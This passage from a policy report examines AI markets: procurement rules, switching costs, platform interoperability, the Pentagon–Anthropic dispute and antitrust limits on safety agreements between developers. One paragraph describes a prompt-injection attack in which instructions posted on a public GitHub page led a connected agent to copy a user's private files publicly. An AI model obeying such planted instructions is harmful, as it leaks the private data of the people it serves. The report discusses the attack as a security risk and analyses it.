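before paying the entry cost. The table assumes an entry cost of 0.012. The last column gives the total benefit to buyers and sellers before subtracting that cost.

| Minimum quality | Newcomer's profit before entry cost | Established firm's price | Buyers served | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.25 | 88% | 0.458 |
| 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 94% | 0.484 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 (stays out) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.375 |

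A minimum of 0.8 improves the newcomer's product and halves the established firm's price, but at 0.9 the newcomer could not recover its entry cost, so the established firm would become a monopolist and double its price. The threshold is about 0.86, which a regulator could find only by knowing the newcomer's costs.

Boccard and Wauthy would instead limit how much the established firm may sell. In their model, if that firm could serve only half of the market, a newcomer with a product almost as good would earn about 0.06, three times its profit without regulation. The newcomer would no longer need an inferior product to avoid a price war, though buyers would pay more because price competition would be weaker. A government could do something similar by capping the share of its own AI spending that any one provider can win.

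A buyer's purchasing standard excludes a newcomer only from sales to that buyer, so it does less damage than a ban. But the cost of proving compliance, like the cost of defending a lawsuit, is still harder for small firms to bear.

### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether a public buyer's standard reaches private customers, using data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Some of these cities required new municipal buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land.

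Cities that adopt such rules tend to be richer and greener than others, and might have attracted more green building anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 cities that had adopted a rule with 180 cities that had not, but that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars. For each year that a rule had been in force, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification. The average city in the comparison had 7.4 private registrations over the eight years. Neighbouring cities without a rule also gained about 0.15 registrations a year.

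The researchers think the rules worked by ending a stand-off in which developers were waiting for architects and builders to learn the standard, while architects and builders were waiting for customers. More professionals qualified in LEED after a city adopted a rule. The rules did not have a larger effect in greener cities, though they should have if they had worked mainly by making developers aware of the standard.

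The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after adoption. They still find an increase in private registrations in the cities with rules, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The increase in neighbouring cities remains clear. They also warn against applying the result where the government buys little, where the standard brings buyers few direct benefits, or where standards are already mature. In construction, by contrast, public bodies account for about a quarter of spending on maintenance and repair, and certified buildings earn higher rents.

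AI meets these conditions only in part. Its safety standards are new, as LEED once was, and suppliers may be waiting for customers to agree on one. But the government's share of spending is small. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026. Private customers also gain little from safeguards that protect other people.

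Simcoe and Toffel also raise the possibility that a sharp pass mark could lower quality, because suppliers who would have exceeded it may settle just above it. An AI provider could do the same with a required benchmark score.

### Government rules for buying AI

The main American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), set them out in the memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, but exempt intelligence agencies and AI for national security systems.

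Agencies must test a system before they buy it whenever practicable, and the contract must let them keep testing it afterwards, for example every quarter. In their own evaluations they must use data they define themselves, which should be as close as possible to what the system will meet in practice and should not be available to the vendor. Withholding the data addresses a weakness of audits and public benchmarks, which a developer can prepare for if it knows the questions. Vought encourages but does not require agencies to demand that a vendor return to an earlier version if an update performs badly.

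The contract must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor. The terms can include the right to move data and models to another supplier, help with the transfer, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without its consent. When comparing bids, agencies can prefer vendors that require no minimum spending and do not favour their own products. Vought also wants agencies to look for suppliers that have not worked with the government before, which could offset some of the advantage that paperwork gives to large firms.

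These tests could also help small buyers, but agencies do not have to publish the results. Vought forbids contracts that stop an agency from sharing them internally, and gives only executive agencies access to a shared library of contract terms and advice. A clinic that cannot afford its own test therefore learns nothing from an agency's test unless the agency chooses to publish the results.

A second memorandum from Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model with its known risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of tests for honesty and bias, and should be able to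 end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its own buyers in May.

The memorandum does not set a minimum score for truthfulness, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. It expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it. Free open-source models are exempt, although agencies should still check them before use.

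The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, has been preparing sample transparency terms for these contracts. In August 2025 it also announced a deal for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic and Google made similar offers. These low prices save public money but weaken an agency's threat to leave, because a provider that earns $1 from the agency has only future contracts to lose. The provider may also expect staff to find the product hard to give up when the price rises, which makes the terms on moving data more important.

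European public bodies can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised in March 2025. They are based on clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the clauses turn duties such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy into promises from the supplier to the buyer. A lighter version covers other systems. A small town can use the clauses to avoid the expense of writing a good contract, but it still lacks a large buyer's power to make the supplier sign one.

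### What private companies want

Companies may want more safety than consumers do. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that business and government customers tend to avoid risk, while consumers know less about the products and may pass some of the risk on to other people. The report draws on documents and dozens of confidential interviews, so its account of what businesses want is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much they would pay for safety.

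A bank that demands protection against data leaks and invented figures is mainly protecting itself. Those demands should make a model more reliable for other customers too, but they do less for people who aren't customers, such as someone whose voice a fraudster clones. Procurement also can't influence a model that a developer uses only internally, because nobody buys it. CNAS suggests that governments require developers to disclose severe risks from such models.

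### A buyer that wanted fewer safeguards

A powerful customer can also press for less caution. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

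Both sides said they were concerned about reliability. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. A refusal is a failure for the officer who gave the order, but it may protect people who have no say in the contract. In such cases, as with drivers and emissions tests, the customer's wishes are a poor guide to safety.

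The courts have disagreed about how far a government may go. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge in California found in August 2026 that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but it could not tell its contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, and in November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

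The dispute has also affected private buyers. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested that military contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract. A government can therefore have much more influence than its share of sales suggests, and it can use that influence to press suppliers to remove safeguards as well as to add them.

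Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon would have found refusing much harder. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because other laboratories sold capable models, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

### Depending on one supplier

A government has much less power over an AI provider when it has no alternative. CNAS warns that if one provider became too big to fail, the government could lose some of its ability to protect national security. The problem can arise even with several providers if switching is expensive.

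Suppose a tax office loses $10 million a year to errors in its AI system, and its contract has two years left. Switching to a rival's system that avoids these errors would save it $20 million. If moving its records and retraining its staff would cost $30 million, the office will stay, and a provider that knows this has little reason to fix the errors. If a contractual right to take its data and customised models elsewhere cuts that cost to $5 million, the office would come out $15 million ahead by leaving, so the provider has to improve the system or lose the customer. But the same right would give the office no leverage if no other provider sold a model good enough for the work.

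## Would interoperability make suppliers compete on reliability?

A contract that lets a tax office take its data elsewhere protects only that tax office. Interoperability, the ability of products from different suppliers to work together or exchange data, could give similar freedom to customers too small to negotiate such a contract. If these customers noticed a product getting worse, its supplier would then lose more of them.

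### What customers will tolerate

Suppose switching to a rival's assistant would cost a user $120 in time and lost data, and she expects to benefit from the switch for two years. If her current assistant gets worse by $50 a year, she will stay, because leaving would save her only $100. She leaves only if the yearly loss exceeds $60, which is the switching cost divided by the number of years she expects to benefit. If portability cuts the switching cost to $20, that threshold falls to $10 a year.

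In a fast-moving market, T may be short. A user who expects her current supplier to catch up within six months will put up with a loss of $240 a year, because the benefit of switching would not last long enough to justify the trouble.

Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers and earns a margin of $50 a year on each, or $50,000 in total. It could save $20 per customer each year by running fewer checks, but the product would be worth $30 a year less to each customer. Every customer expects to use the service for two more years, so those who notice the decline leave if switching costs them less than $60. Switching costs are spread evenly across customers, from zero to the maximum in the table.

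| Highest switching cost | Customers who notice | Customers who leave | Yearly profit with fewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | All | 150 | $59,500 |
| $100 | All | 600 | $28,000 |
| $100 | One in five | 120 | $61,600 |
| Zero | One in five | 200 | $56,000 |

Cheaper switching makes the supplier keep its checks if every customer would notice their absence. But the supplier gains by dropping the checks if only one customer in five would notice, even when switching is free.

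Easier switching may also push down prices, which weakens the reward for honesty in Klein and Leffler's model. If the margin in the second row fell from $50 to $10, the supplier would earn $10,000 with its checks and $12,000 without them, so it would drop them after all. Kranton's model suggests the opposite effect on prices, because customers won by a price cut are less likely to stay if they can leave easily.

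### What suppliers could open

Data portability lets users take their files, past conversations and settings to another supplier. EU law has given individuals a right to it since 2018, but the right generally excludes conclusions that a company has drawn about a person, which may be the most useful data an AI assistant has.

Common interfaces matter more to businesses. A firm that wants to use 5 models with 20 tools, such as its calendar and customer database, needs 100 connectors if every pair requires its own. With a shared standard it needs 25, one for each model and each tool, and a sixth model adds 1 instead of 20. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. Its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new body within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Google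 had already given the foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another.

Access to operating systems and messaging platforms determines what a rival can offer once a user has switched. If a more accurate assistant cannot respond to a voice command or act inside other apps, and a user values those features at $40 a year, its other advantages must be worth at least $40 a year to make up for the loss. A one-time switching cost of $40 would require an advantage of only $20 a year over two years.

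Downstream firms also need access to the models themselves. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was buying the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Open-weight models reduce this risk, though their users still need somewhere to find them. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, could tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware.

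### How easily buyers change models

The best data on switching come from businesses that pay for models by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface for a fee of about 5 per cent. OpenRouter customers can name a fallback model and set the conditions for using it, so switching is about as easy there as it is anywhere.

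The leading models changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. Performance that was the best available in 2023 became about a thousand times cheaper, and open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores. Yet closed models still handled about three quarters of the traffic in December 2025, so customers evidently chose them for reasons the scores didn't capture, possibly reliability or habit.

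Customers can also change models without changing suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took most of their traffic from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. They interpret this to mean that customers see real differences between suppliers, though switching costs could produce the same pattern.

On Azure, the share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to just over 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several models sent over 90 per cent of their requests to one of them, so they seem to have been experimenting with the others more than keeping them as backups. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so these figures are evidence of firms choosing among models but provide little evidence about their use of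 rival suppliers.

In one part of their research, Demirer and colleagues come close to measuring the mechanism in the example. Several companies often run the same open model, and the researchers compared these companies' daily traffic as their prices and speeds changed. A 10 per cent higher price was associated with about 10 per cent less use, while a 10 per cent longer wait for the first word was associated with only about 1 per cent less. At that rate, a company that doubled its customers' wait would lose about 9 per cent of its traffic.

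These are short-run responses, and customers may react more strongly to a delay that lasts for months. The researchers also warn that they could not remove every other influence on prices. But the estimates suggest that easy switching does not make customers leave as soon as a problem appears, even a visible one. The comparison does not measure how customers respond to wrong answers.

A common interface also leaves firms with the large cost of retesting when they switch models. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so a careful firm has to test everything again. If it has 300 automated tasks and spends $200 testing each, switching costs $60,000 even when connecting the new model is free. A firm that builds a reusable set of tests can lower that cost and will also catch more of its current supplier's mistakes. Both effects make its threat to leave more credible.

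### Memory, agents and bundles

Switching chatbots is becoming harder for consumers than it was in the first years, because the products now remember more about them. In April 2025 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Anthropic later let users import, as text, what another chatbot had remembered about them. Text can convey a nut allergy or the name of a child's school, but it is less clear that it can convey what an assistant has learned about which emails its user wants to answer at once. A company with few users has an interest in making imports easy, while the market leader has less reason to help users export their memories.

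Switching agents also means moving permissions and standing tasks. Someone who lets an agent pay bills and rearrange appointments must grant those permissions again to the new agent, and may miss a payment during the move. The people who rely on an agent most therefore find it hardest to leave, although they also lose the most when it fails. As in Spence's model, where the supplier sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, the supplier has little reason to respond to these users.

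Bundling can keep customers from switching even when all their data are portable. Suppose a company sells office software for $28 a month without an AI assistant and $30 with one, and a rival sells an assistant for $20. A customer who switches assistants saves $2 and pays $20, so the rival's assistant has to be worth $18 a month more to the customer than the bundled one. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has raised a similar concern that cloud companies could favour their own AI products through bundling or better access to computing power.

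### When telephone numbers became portable

The best-known evidence on what happens when a regulator reduces switching costs comes from telephone companies. Brian Viard (2007) studied toll-free numbers in the United States, which businesses advertise and are reluctant to change. From May 1993, a business could keep its number when it changed telephone company. AT&T's margins on its toll-free contracts then fell. They could have risen instead, because lock-in gives a company a reason to charge existing customers more but also a reason to attract new ones with low prices.

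In November 2003, American mobile phone customers became able to keep their numbers when they switched carriers. Minjung Park (2011) found that average prices then fell by about 1 per cent for the plans with the fewest minutes, 5 per cent for medium plans and 7 per cent for the largest. Heavy users gained most, perhaps because more people had their numbers.

Both studies measured prices, so they show that switching costs had been protecting the telephone companies from competition, but not that calls became clearer or dropped less often. One could reasonably expect some improvement in call quality, since customers notice it at once. The case for expecting fewer hidden errors in AI products is much weaker. A phone number is also far easier to move than the information an assistant has stored about its user.

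### Android, WhatsApp and search

The most detailed rules on opening a platform to AI come from the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to give rival assistants the same access to Android phones that its own assistant, Gemini, has. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features. They include starting an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen, and operating other apps in the background, for example to order groceries from a shopping list. Google must provide the features to rivals free of charge by 1 August 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

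A companion decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027 at a price set by a formula. Chatbots that search the web are eligible to receive the data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Such data could help a chatbot find the right page, which is one part of giving a correct answer.

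Google appealed in September. According to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), it argues that Android is already open to other services. It also argues that the rules on search data lack adequate safeguards and user consent. An appeal to the EU courts does not in itself suspend a decision, but the deadlines are in 2027 and 2028, so nobody can yet observe an effect on quality.

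The dispute over WhatsApp has moved faster. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp's users, which left only Meta AI. In March 2026 it let them back in for a fee. The European Commission judged the fee equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order was only the second of its kind under the EU's current competition rules. It lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

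Meta complains that some of the world's largest companies, including OpenAI, now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that they strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May.

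The complaint about payment has some merit for reliability. A platform that must carry its rivals' traffic for free has little reason to spend money making the connection reliable. A fee that covered the platform's costs could give it a reason, though a regulator would have to stop the platform from setting the fee so high that it excluded every rival.

A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies, set in September 2025, bar Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app and require it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default. A default acts as a mild switching cost because many users never change it, even though doing so takes only a minute.

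Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want the court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), and the states want a ban on paying for default positions on phones. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Google complains that the government is demanding more than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) considers the remedies far too weak. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs on the government's side.

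### Does open access make products less safe?

An assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app can do serious damage if an attacker takes control of it. Google warns that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass the phone's safety protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google gains commercially from keeping rivals out, but the risk is real. In May 2025, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could steal private files from someone who had used the Model Context Protocol to connect an agent to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attacker posted instructions on a public page. When the user asked the agent to read that page, it followed the instructions and copied private files to a public location.

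That attack also shows how open interfaces can blur responsibility. GitHub delivered the page, the protocol carried it, and the model followed instructions in text that it should have treated only as information. A victim might reasonably blame any of the companies involved. If customers cannot tell whose product failed, the companies share a reputation, which creates the weak incentives that Baniak and Grajzl describe. When one company supplies the phone, the assistant and the apps, customers at least know whom to blame.

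The European Commission lets Google require certification before an assistant can use five of Android's most sensitive features, including operating other apps and reading the data they store. To be certified, an assistant must meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. According to the Commission, Google must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027, and the assessment of each application may take no more than four weeks. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm.

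Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google, or an outside body it approves, decides whether Google's own competitors qualify. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are vague, such as a requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. The Commission had been stricter with Apple, ruling that a platform may not choose which outsiders benefit from access. The Commission also dropped a plan to publish most of Google's progress reports as they fall due, so competitors will find it harder to spot obstruction.

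Handing the work to independent certifiers would reduce Google's incentive to be too strict with rivals. But certifiers that compete for applicants' fees have a reason to be too lenient, as did the garages that tested car emissions. A certifier that a regulator appoints and pays would avoid both problems. Tests should also cover Gemini, since a flaw in the assistant with the most users would expose the most people.

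Certification deals mainly with security. Rivals with equal access could still compete on speed, price and charm while neglecting errors that users cannot see, and certification does less to prevent this. Easier switching between English hospitals in the 1990s, for example, would not have helped patients learn which ones were safe.

A common interface could help here if regulators used it to collect evidence. When several assistants act through the same channel, the phone can record in one format which assistant booked the wrong flight or needed the user to undo its work. Those records would raise privacy questions and miss bad advice that never led to an action, but they would make some hidden failures visible and identify the assistant responsible. In the earlier example with switching costs of up to $100, the supplier dropped its checks when one customer in five noticed. If half noticed,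 300 would leave and its profit would fall to $49,000, slightly less than it would earn by keeping the checks.

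## May competing developers agree on safety limits?

If AI developers hurry because each expects the others to, they could agree to slow down without merging. But an agreement to hold back a better product can also make them a cartel.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made an early case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They argue that AI companies face less pressure for safety from customers, courts and regulators than most other companies do, partly because customers and regulators struggle to judge complex models. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but regulation and liability limit how far they can cut corners. The paper's argument, like the race models, assumes that going first brings an advantage.

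### When developers would keep their word

Suppose two developers can each cooperate, by testing before release, or defect. A developer earns a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only it defects, and d if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it cooperates when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Cooperation is therefore more likely when developers trust each other (high p), gain a lot from joint restraint (high a), and lose little if the other side cheats (high b). It is also more likely when developers gain little from cheating, whether one cheats (low c) or both do (low d).

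In the earlier release example with a 6–4 split and a shared early loss, a is 4, b is 3.2, c is 3.8 and d is 3.5. A developer then waits only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to wait. A penalty of 0.1 for early release lowers that threshold to 40 per cent. If the first to release would instead keep 70 per cent of the market, even developers that trusted each other completely would wait only if the penalty were more than 0.6.

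Industries have tried to police themselves before. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

Companies face the same kind of problem in a price war, where each gains by cutting its price but all would earn more if none did. Customers benefit from the price war, so an agreement cannot be legal just because it would make every company better off. The conditions that make a safety agreement stable, such as repeated dealings and conduct that rivals can observe, also help a price-fixing cartel last.

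### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few types, including bare agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification.

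In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might put a joint pause on AI development in this second group. Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the market.

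The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp is also doubtful about bare agreements to restrain innovation. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), he argues that competitors making such an agreement would choose the amount of innovation that maximises their profits, which is almost certainly too little. He cites a 1969 case in which the government accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting that they had done so.

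For example, suppose two developers each spend $100 million a month on upgrades that mainly win customers from each other. A joint delay would save them $600 million every three months but cost customers $750 million in lost benefits. If testing in the first three months prevented $400 million of harm, the delay would leave society $250 million better off. If another three months prevented only $60 million of harm, extending the delay would leave society $90 million worse off. The developers would save the same amount in both periods, so they have a reason to extend the delay even when it leaves society worse off.

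### Standards and the rivals they exclude

Hovenkamp prefers an open standard-setting organisation, which writes technical requirements that any company can try to meet. About 600 such private organisations operate in the United States. An organisation's members can agree not to use a product it has identified as unsafe, and insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that fail its standards.

Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. A challenger must show that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. In *Eliason*, a refrigerator maker failed to overturn the National Sanitation Foundation's standards. The court said the company had to show either discrimination or conduct that was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

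*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how competitors can use a safety standard to keep out a rival product. Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit, which were traditionally made of steel. A maker of plastic conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the association's widely used electrical code. Steel producers argued that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel producers could be liable under antitrust law. Hovenkamp notes that the association later approved plastic conduit, which is now common.

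An AI standard could create a similar conflict. Suppose a group of developers required every powerful model to run on its maker's own servers, so that the maker could withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The rule would have a safety advantage, but it would also exclude downloadable models, whose competition limits what the group's members can charge. A fair process would let the makers of downloadable models propose other safeguards and give the decision to people who don't work for either side.

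### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step but said some forms of coordination would need government support. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

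OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different activities. Under existing law, developers take relatively little risk when they exchange information about dangerous faults, but much more if they promise one another to delay their products.

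Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly supported Amodei's proposal, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

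Plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Public support for the same proposal does not prove one by itself, and it is weaker evidence than a private promise to postpone a particular model. But even a weak case can deter cooperation, because American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses.

Critics also question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

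Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure and gains 10 points a quarter, while a rival's scores 80 and gains 15. Without a limit, the rival catches up in a year. If nobody may gain more than 5 points a quarter, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the rule lasts. If nobody may pass 110 without stronger safeguards, the rival reaches 110 in two quarters. A limit on the rate of progress therefore deserves more suspicion when the leader proposes it, although it may be the better safeguard if the main danger is sudden change.

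### What Congress has proposed

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Banks's office presented it mainly as a way for American companies to defend themselves against China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). But the bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks.

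The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance, but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase overall security risk.

The bill covers dangers such as weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It does not cover ordinary unreliability, so companies could not use it to agree on how often a chatbot may give bad medical advice. It also makes the notices confidential, which protects security information but makes it harder for customers and excluded rivals to tell whether a delay has lasted too long.

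Robert Latta, a Republican, had proposed a similar exemption in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also require notice to the FTC, and would withdraw protection if either agency decided that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. This would give officials more power to stop a cartel but leave companies less certain that their agreement would remain legal.

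Senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Google supports the Schiff–Banks bill, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Republican senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

Antitrust experts have been sceptical too. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, published selected anonymous answers without saying how many people replied, so its article is better evidence of the arguments than of how widely experts share them.

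Several of the experts suggested that the Justice Department answer companies' requests for business review letters, which state whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A company could get a letter faster than Congress could pass a law, but the letter would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

### Which kind of agreement?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several forms of cooperation. They differ greatly in how much safety they could add and how much competition they could remove. The table roughly compares four designs.

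| Design | Possible gain in safety | Possible loss of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident data | Moderate | Small |
| Common tests | Moderate | Small if outsiders help to write them |
| Release limits | Large if all leading developers take part | Large |
| Government-supervised standards | Large if the regulator can detect violations | Moderate |

Sharing incident data helps most when developers' models have the same faults. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance per month of discovering a fault. One working alone takes ten months on average to find it. If all five share their discoveries, the average falls to about two and a half months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though it has published few details.

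When developers share reports of faults that customers can see, each developer gains less from fixing a fault first, because its rivals learn about it at the same time. This loss is smaller for faults that harm outsiders, since customers were not rewarding developers for fixing those anyway. The reports should leave out prices and launch dates, which competitors could use to coordinate.

**Common tests** can strengthen competition by letting buyers compare products on failures they could not find themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Rivals have the skill to find faults, but they might exaggerate them, or go easy on a competitor that will soon test their own models. An independent tester would reduce both problems. However, if everyone relies on the same test, all the models that pass may share the faults it misses. A required pass mark also has the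 same problems as other minimum quality standards.

**Release limits** directly restrain the race between developers, so they offer the largest gain when developers would otherwise release dangerous models. In one proposal that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but developers have little assurance that others will follow. A binding promise gives more assurance but is also clearer evidence of an illegal agreement.

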